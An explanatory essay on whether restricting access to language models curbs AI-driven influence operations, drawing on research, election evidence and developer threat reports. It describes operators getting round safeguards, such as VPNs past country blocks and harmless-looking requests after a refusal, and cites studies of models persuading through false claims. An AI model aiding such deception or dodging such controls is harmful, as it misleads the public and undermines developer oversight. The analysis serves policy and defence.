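# Should AI developers restrict model access to prevent AI-automated influence operations?

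## What restricting access means, and the argument for it

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Concealment makes it an influence operation, even if the message is true. The operators may work for a foreign government, a domestic politician or a marketing firm that sells the service. A well-known example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose employees posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists and wrote directly to members of both communities. In 2016 they used Facebook to set up protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston that would not otherwise have taken place. Investigators often recognise fake accounts like these by small mistakes, such as a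 misused idiom or a backtick where an American would type an apostrophe.

A language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, makes few mistakes of that kind and costs very little to use. What its developer can do about misuse depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers. Users reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can see those requests, refuse them and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numbers set during training, are public. In 2022 a researcher took one such model, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on posts from the message board 4chan, and had it post more than 30,000 messages there. The original model's developer could not stop this by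 closing an account. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch.

### The 2023 report

The report by Goldstein and colleagues came out of a year-long collaboration between Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models. In October 2021, the three organisations held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. The report draws on the workshop but does not claim to represent its consensus. It lists its authors' ties to AI developers as a possible source of bias. It covers text but not images or video, because researchers had studied text less, machine-written text is especially hard to recognise, and access to text generation was spreading fast.

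Goldstein and colleagues organised their predictions using a scheme that disinformation researchers already used, which divides a campaign into actors, behaviour and content. They expected cheaper writing to draw in new actors and to favour firms that run operations for hire. On behaviour, they expected larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages on one platform before a move to the next, and new tactics such as chatbots that argue with a target one to one. On content, a model could supply the fluency and cultural knowledge that a foreign propagandist lacks. It could also make campaigns harder to find by wording every post differently, since investigators often find them because operators paste the same text repeatedly. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that operators would find language models useful, but much less sure how.

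To use a model, an operator needs a capable model to exist, reliable access to it, a way to spread its output, and an audience open to the message. The report sorts possible defences by which of these needs they target, which gives four stages: model construction, model access, dissemination and belief formation. For instance, developers could try to build models whose output is easier to detect, platforms could demand proof that a person is behind an account, and schools could teach media literacy.

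Goldstein and colleagues describe five restrictions at the access stage. First, a developer can require applicants to declare their intended use and cut them off if they depart from it. OpenAI began this way with GPT-3 but had moved to a faster, more automated sign-up by late 2021. Second, a developer can forbid customers to build applications that let anyone submit text to the model, since an operator could otherwise gain access through someone else's chatbot. Third, it can admit only trusted institutions, as Huawei seems at first to have planned for its PanGu-α model. Fourth, it can cap the number of outputs per user or review accounts that request unusually many, which would hamper mass posting but do little against a campaign that needs only a few news articles. Fifth, it can filter requests, as OpenAI tried to do with violent, adult and political requests to its image generator DALL·E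 2, but someone has to update the filter with every new controversy. Vetting applicants can also fail because political actors increasingly hire outside firms, some of which look like ordinary marketing agencies and can truthfully declare legitimate business.

The report rates each defence on four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone knows how to do it, and social feasibility is whether the necessary institutions could and would do it. Downside risk is the harm the defence might cause, and impact is how much it would reduce the threat. The ratings below are for limits on use and for a related proposal, that developers agree on norms for when and how to release models.

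| Criterion | Limits on the use of hosted models | Norms for releasing models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Some developers already impose them | No new technology needed |
| Social feasibility | Providers must coordinate, and each has a reason to defect | Providers must coordinate, and open-source developers may ignore the norm |
| Downside risk | More power for a few providers; some legitimate users lose out | Know-how gathers in fewer companies; useful progress may slow |
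| Impact | Could reduce the threat, provided no comparable open model exists | Could limit access to leading models, but not to those already public |

Restrictions on access are weakest on social feasibility. Goldstein and colleagues call limits on use a classic collective action problem: they work best if every provider adopts them, but a provider that adopts them alone annoys its customers while influence operators move to a laxer competitor. This displacement threatens every form of restriction. The report does not conclude that restriction is pointless. As long as the best hosted model is clearly better than the best open one, having to use the worse model raises an operator's costs. Micah Musser, a co-author, set out to calculate by how much in a separate cost model.

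The report is a survey of possible measures, though later debate has sometimes treated it as a call for restriction. It explicitly does not endorse any one measure or set of measures, and it found none that was at once feasible, politically workable, free of serious side effects and highly effective. It does make the weaker claim that companies that have built large language models have a responsibility to take reasonable steps against the harm those models do.

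### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI had tried out the idea four years earlier. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, flood social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision", and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

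The original announcement gave no schedule for releasing the rest. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI adopted staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, says the purpose was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The small February model had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August (OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million), while selected partners got the larger models early. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a model of the full size. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, as Synced reported.

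OpenAI reported its findings when it released the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the medium one. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI was more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which was too little to rely on the detector alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

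That last finding is hard to interpret because the public had only the smaller versions during those nine months. A lack of abuse could mean that withholding the full model had worked, or that GPT-2 was never much use to a propagandist. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know of every threat. A capable amateur could put the model to use. When Idaho asked for public comments on its Medicaid programme in October 2019, a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, and volunteers in a follow-up survey could not tell them from human ones.

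Many researchers had disliked the decision from the start. Two days into the argument, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers as reacting largely negatively, thinking the model was nothing special and suspecting a bid for publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, mocked the "puffy press release" in a post that Zeus News reproduced. The Next Web complained that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which led to a wave of headlines about an AI too dangerous to release when the news was an improved text generator.

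Hugh Zhang (2019) made the more substantial case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. In Zhang's view, society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a nuclear bomb does not protect anyone from fallout. But a deceptive technology, Zhang argued, loses most of its power once everybody knows what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done society little harm even though any schoolchild can use it. Zhang concluded that secrecy would protect nobody and would damage a field that advances by building on published work, but allowed for a short delay before release, with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language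 Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The Photoshop comparison only partly fits influence operations. A reader who knows that machines can write still cannot tell which of a hundred indignant commenters is a machine, because the deception is more about who is writing than about the text. General suspicion also has a downside. Goldstein and colleagues warn that people who expect bots everywhere may dismiss any argument they dislike as fake, which some operators would welcome.

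With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI dropped the plan of eventually releasing the weights and offered the model only through an interface. It allowed uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and said it would consider social media posts case by case. OpenAI was motivated partly by fear of mass-produced disinformation, but it also wanted to make money and had strategic reasons. In October 2022 Sam Altman, its chief executive, proposed to the board that it release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability because this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came to light in a lawsuit. A developer's stated safety reasons for opening or closing a model are therefore not always its only ones. Willison also recorded that by 2025 Altman was saying OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing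 weights.

The theory behind the interface comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled channel without giving them the means to copy or alter it. Shevlane's main argument for it is that developers cannot allow good uses and prevent bad ones by publishing only part of a model's design, because users either know too little to run the model or know enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers, for example, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but anyone who found a substitute for that code online could run the chatbot. Developers also cannot take back a model once it has been downloaded, and recipients can pass it on. If the model stays on the developer's server, the developer can require a login, watch for abuse, limit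 the number of queries and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. GPT-2's staged release does not count as structured access by this standard, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at propaganda, and nothing stopped users from modifying them.

Staged release can also fail outright. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

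Shevlane responds to the objection that structured access puts power in the hands of a few companies. He argues that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that companies apply. This is a good reply to the claim that openness is automatically democratic. It is a weaker defense of the present arrangement, in which outside rules are mostly missing and the company decides.

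### Three policies and one argument

"Restricting access" can mean three things. A developer can police the users of a hosted model, which means letting almost anyone sign up but setting rules, looking for violations and closing accounts. It can withhold the weights, so that people can use the model but nobody outside can run or retrain a private copy. Or it can withhold the model altogether, as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2 for most of 2019 and as DeepMind was still doing with Gopher in 2022. Policing only works if the weights stay private, because an operator with a copy doesn't need an account. But a company can keep its weights private for commercial reasons and still hardly check its users.

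The case for restriction, in any of these senses, rests on four premises:

1. Language models give operators real uplift: an operation achieves more, or costs less, with a model than the same operation would without one.
2. A developer who controls access to a model can deny operators that uplift.
3. Operators cannot get equal help elsewhere.
4. The gain exceeds the cost to legitimate users, and no cheaper defence does as well.

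The argument works only if all four premises hold for the same policy. All three policies rely on the premise about uplift, which is not obviously true, since influence operations flourished before language models existed. Denial is hardest for a developer that polices users, because it has to identify operators among a large number of mostly honest users. The main evidence on how well companies do this is the threat reports in which they describe the accounts they have closed. A developer that withholds its model can deny operators access without having to identify them, unless someone steals the model.

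The third premise again raises the problem of displacement. The effect of closing an account depends on what the operator can get from a competitor or run on its own computers. The effect of withholding a model's weights depends on what they would add to those already in circulation, which is known in the debate over open models as marginal risk. Some operators may not need anyone else's model. Goldstein and colleagues doubt that much can stop a rich and determined state from building its own.

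The policies differ most in the burdens they impose. Policing use subjects honest users to some monitoring and the occasional wrong refusal. Withholding weights deprives researchers and small firms of a model they could inspect and adapt, and withholding the model entirely prevents anyone outside the company from using it. Each policy also has to be better than the alternatives, which include provenance (a verifiable record of where content came from) and cooperation between developers and platforms. For example, Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a developer could store its model's outputs so that a platform could ask whether the model had produced a suspicious batch of posts. They expected this to put off fewer customers than strict checks before granting access.

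## Whether AI makes influence operations more effective

Arguments about uplift often conflate three ways a language model could help an influence operation. It could make each message more persuasive. It could make messages cheaper to produce, so that the operator puts out more of them or employs fewer people. Or it could extend the operation's reach, meaning the number of people in the target audience who see a message and pay attention to it. Reach and persuasion multiply, so even a very persuasive message has no effect if nobody reads it. Extra volume helps only if it brings in more readers, hides the operation better or frees money for something else.

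### Articles and conversations

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. The study used six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Russia or Iran. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, given a sentence or two containing the original's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. In December 2021, the research team asked 8,221 US adults whether they agreed with the articles' claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version.

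A little human work closed the gap between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer significantly below the original. With better-written prompts and only the best article on each topic, it reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates GPT-3's performance, because the researchers picked the best articles by their survey scores, which an operator would not have. GPT-3 therefore roughly matched human propagandists, and its benefit to an operator was that it saved labour, especially for one without fluent English writers.

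A newer model can also argue back. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to argue for one side, and their ratings shifted by about nine points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. By comparison, campaign advertisements move vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, according to a benchmark cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025).

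Models were more persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Their claims were often wrong. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added less than half a point on average. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring, though they found little benefit from conversation either. Training had a larger effect than tailoring. The Hackenburg team used a second model to choose the draft reply that seemed most likely to change the listener's mind, which raised a small open-weight model's effect from about six points to nine, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

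By 2026 models were more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online. In a separate test, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

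The models' advantage seems to come from speed. They sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed a model down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations on political issues, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither group's effect on donations had lasted.

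Few operators of influence operations employ champions, so the comparison with ordinary people is probably more relevant. Operators also lie, and lying does not seem to make a model much less persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it. But a later correction reversed the effect, and people whom a model had drawn towards a conspiracy theory did little to promote it when they wrote mock social media posts.

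### Getting people to listen

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. In the 2026 experiments on political issues, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the model made about 37 checkable claims with nobody arguing the other side. A social media post has room for one or two claims and competes with everything else on the screen. It can't answer a reader's particular objection, and the reader can scroll past before finishing the first sentence. People who volunteer to discuss a policy with a stranger may also hold their views on it less firmly than people who don't.

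In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

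Participants in their experiment were already using the manipulated chatbot, which made the propagandist's task easier in one respect. An outside operator would first have to persuade people to adopt the chatbot, or approach them as a stranger. American campaigns did the latter in the 2026 midterms, using AI to text voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 people gets 1,700 replies. Even if everyone who replied shifted as far as the open-conversation group did, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters, and much of that gain would probably fade.

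Reaching people also costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, they estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is useful but not revolutionary, and it applies to open campaigns, whereas a covert operator also has to keep fake accounts running.

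Operators can instead place stories in outlets that already have readers, though the model's text then has to satisfy an editor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported an Iranian effort to place almost 100 invented news stories in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

### A Russian site before and after

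The best field evidence on volume comes from DC Weekly, a Russia-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023 for *Generative propaganda*. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators published some of the model's notes with the articles. One note identified the model as GPT-3, and another explained that the article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a bad light.

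After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline because activity had dropped shortly before the switch, and using those weeks would have exaggerated the gain. The site also drew on more kinds of sources and ran more foreign news, including more about Ukraine and Israel. It wrote more about guns and crime as well, which the wars in those two countries did not account for. A measure of how many topics the average article mixed rose by about half.

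To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 US adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators had more than doubled their output without any measurable loss of quality. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else, such as staffing, changed at the same time, and they studied only one site. They also counted articles published rather than articles read.

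Most of those articles probably served as cover. DC Weekly's successes were more than a dozen carefully written false stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that accused President Zelensky of buying luxury yachts. The steady flow of rewritten news made the site look like a plausible source for such stories. A model that cheaply fills a fake newspaper is therefore useful even if nobody finds its articles convincing. GPT-3 was enough for this job, so withholding a much stronger model would not have removed the benefit.

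### Elections since 2024

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no evidence that viral AI-made disinformation or deepfakes measurably changed the result of the British, French or European Parliament elections in 2024. They counted 16 viral cases during the British general election and 11 in the other two elections combined, in a year when many people had expected AI to disrupt elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine WIRED. They saw no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

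The US midterms of November 2026 looked similar, although the technology had improved much. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost badly, Tadepalli reports. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the advertisements had won voters over late in the campaign, one would expect the polls to have underestimated the Republicans instead. James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

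Results like these rule out a large effect but not a small one. A half-point shift decides some elections, but nobody can separate it from all the other reasons people vote as they do. The polling argument is even weaker, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The advertisements were also open campaigning by known parties, so they reveal little about covert operations. Counts of deepfakes include only those somebody noticed, and people running a good influence operation try to avoid notice.

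An operator may also have goals other than changing votes, such as starting a protest, discrediting a dissident or making an online community so unpleasant that people leave. These elections took place while developers and platforms were closing accounts and refusing some requests. As with GPT-2 in 2019, an absence of visible harm could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

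### Whether the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), which addressed worries that AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. They argued that there was already far more misinformation than anybody could read, and that demand limits its spread, since only a small minority seeks it out, usually because it suits their politics or because they distrust mainstream sources. They pointed out that propagandists could already make convincing fakes but mostly didn't bother, because an old photograph with a false caption works well enough. They also noted that targeted messages were possible before language models and had shown limited effects, and that an operator still has to get each message to the right person.

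The later evidence supports them on personalisation and, though it is limited, on quantity. The evidence on quality is harder to reconcile with their argument, because a model in conversation is now more persuasive than trained people. Simon accepted this in September 2026 but called persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon thinks the hard part is getting someone's attention and then changing an opinion they already hold.

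The argument addresses only false information, but an influence operation can also spread true information through invented people. A hundred invented residents who all oppose a new mosque are persuasive because there are so many of them, and demand for misinformation has little to do with it. The experiments described here each paired one reader with an article or a conversation partner, so they do not measure how well a manufactured crowd works.

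Defenders of restriction also reply that the reassuring evidence is out of date. Earlier studies had found language models no more persuasive than standard campaign methods, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed campaign advertisements. The 2024 elections took place before these models existed, and the AI content that worried people then was mostly pictures, recordings and posts. The Hackenburg team noted in 2026 that covert operators have reportedly begun to hold two-way text conversations with the public. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that such conversations can change behaviour as well as opinions.

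This is a good reply about persuasion, but a more eloquent model does not by itself get strangers to answer its messages. Mass persuasion of voters therefore remains the least proven use of AI in influence operations. More eloquent models are more worrying when an operator needs to persuade only a few people. The Internet Research Agency got rival crowds onto a Houston street by writing to activists, and the Iranian operators needed only a handful of editors. Activists and editors answer messages from strangers as part of their work, and a patient, well-informed model could correspond with thousands of them at once.

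## Whether controls on hosted models stop propagandists

A developer that hosts its own model can try to keep operators from using it in several ways. It can set rules on what customers may not do and block connections from countries it does not serve, which for OpenAI include Russia and China. It can train the model to refuse individual requests, or use a separate filter to intercept them. It can also run software that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests and passes cases to human investigators, who can close accounts. Finally, it can mark the model's output so that other people can recognise it later. The second premise, that a developer who controls access can deny operators the model's help, depends on how well these measures work.

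### Rules for elections

Several developers tightened their political rules for 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections. That January, OpenAI announced that nobody could use its models to build tools for political campaigning or lobbying, chatbots posing as candidates, or anything that discouraged people from voting. The company blocked its image generator from depicting real candidates, and later counted more than 250,000 rejected requests in the month before the US presidential election. Anthropic also banned the use of its models for campaigning and lobbying, and Google limited the election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer.

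Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Their eight commitments included assessing their models for election risks, looking for deceptive AI content on their platforms and telling the public what they were doing. The accord covered faked audio, video and images but not text, which is what operators mostly ask language models for. A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* and found that, without mandatory reporting or independent checks, outsiders could not tell how well the companies had kept their promises.

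The companies' rules have since diverged. In September 2025 Anthropic dropped its general ban on campaign and lobbying material but still forbade deception and voter targeting. OpenAI kept its ban on campaigning and lobbying when it rewrote its policies a month later. Influence operators are unlikely to obey either company's rules, so the rules matter mainly as grounds for closing accounts.

OpenAI also changed how it weighs persuasion when deciding whether to release a model. Its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing models for severe dangers, originally covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated "high" on any of these after safeguards. In April 2025 the company took persuasion off the list, so persuasiveness was no longer a possible reason to withhold a model. OpenAI said it would instead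 handle the problem through its guidelines for model behaviour, its ban on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

### What OpenAI has caught

OpenAI's threat reports are the fullest public record of that policing. An early one, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, described operators who used the company's models to write comments and articles, invent biographies for fake accounts, translate text and fix simple code. In the two and a half years to October 2026, OpenAI exposed 30 covert operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

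OpenAI rates the impact of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before joining the company as an investigator. A Category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category 2 operation either appears on several platforms or reaches several communities on one platform, and a Category 3 operation does both. In Category 4, mainstream media pick up the material. In Category 5, a celebrity or politician responds to it or repeats it, and in Category 6, it leads to a change of policy or a call for violence. The scale measures how far material spreads, which is easier to observe than whether anyone believed it.

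In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, with five of the original plan's six parts in place. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also reports that the user's other documents mentioned hundreds of staff, as well as locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had used the models.

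The refusal seems to have hindered the operators very little. Their campaign failed anyway. The most popular YouTube video OpenAI found had four views. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so the platforms probably did it more damage than ChatGPT's refusal did.

A second Chinese case shows how ordinary the requests can look. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a private company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and complained on X that data centres were raising household electricity bills. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for them, but it wrote the comments about electricity, which accompanied links to real news stories and expressed a view that many Americans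 hold. The operators' behaviour across many requests gave them away. For example, they wrote in Chinese while asking for posts by various invented Americans. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity.

### The Russian think tank and the Iranian journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) is a harder test because it covers two operations that reached real audiences. The Russian one ran a think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the centre's local employees produced most of its original material and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

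The operators also claimed to have emailed schools while posing as an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles despise. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. When the story reached Poland, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it had given, because a politician had responded.

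A content filter could have caught little of the operators' work, because they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which look much like other office documents. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. A filter might have blocked those, but they were a minority of the work, and Russian agencies were forging documents long before language models existed. The operators got around OpenAI's country block with VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from.

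But the internal reports gave OpenAI's investigators an account of the whole operation, including parts that had nothing to do with AI. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so OpenAI had to check their claims against public evidence.

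Something similar had happened two months earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. ChatGPT had written posts promoting the institute but none of the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's work.

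In both Russian cases, monitoring exposed an operation that refusals would barely have slowed. This leaves developers with an awkward choice between refusing an operator's first suspicious request, which teaches investigators little about the rest of the operation, and continuing to watch while the operator gets more help from the model.

The Iranian operators got more out of ChatGPT. They used it to refine long English articles about the US–Iran conflict and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles published across about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. Linvill thinks that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled to write English that these outlets would accept. Losing their accounts therefore deprives the operators of something useful, but the bans came late, as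 the articles date from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the operators' social media comments, which few people noticed, in Category 2.

Publishing the findings may harm an operation more than closing its accounts. Propagandists can open a new account in minutes, but a think tank that took more than a year to build is much less useful to them once its staff and readers know who runs it. The Middle East Monitor, a British site that had published at least 21 of the Iranian articles, has taken down the invented authors' pages.

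### How far to trust the threat reports

Other companies see different parts of the problem. In April 2025 Anthropic described a firm that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. The firm used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write posts and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share real people's posts. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranians accounted for three-quarters of the Gemini use it had linked to influence operators. Microsoft also looks for AI-made fakes in circulation, whichever model produced them. Its *Digital Defense Report 2025* counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, more than double the figure for July 2024. The rise may only reflect better detection, but it gives no sign that account bans were reducing the total.

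A developer sees only what people do with its own models, and it misses any operator who never arouses suspicion. It also decides which cases to publish, and it has a commercial interest in looking vigilant and in reporting that the operations it missed at first did little damage. It can count the accounts it has closed but not the posts those closures prevented. According to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein, the 2023 report's lead author, warned against reading too much into OpenAI's findings from May 2024.

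The impact ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI first placed an operation in Category 3 largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including those at VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges.

Banned operators also come back. Another 2025 OpenAI report titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to people whom OpenAI had banned in 2024. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi led investigators to a website that OpenAI had already tied to a Chinese network in May 2024. Even so, operators who have to keep opening accounts and hiding their location lose time and money. How much they lose depends on how often developers detect them, a rate that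 Musser had to assume in the cost model.

### What refusals cost honest users

Developers could make their models refuse more often, and some already do. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference across 17 models from eight providers. It asked them to write social media posts supporting claims that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources were spreading, and that would do serious harm if many people believed them. Some requests were plain, while others gave the model a role to play. None mentioned propaganda or where the claim came from.

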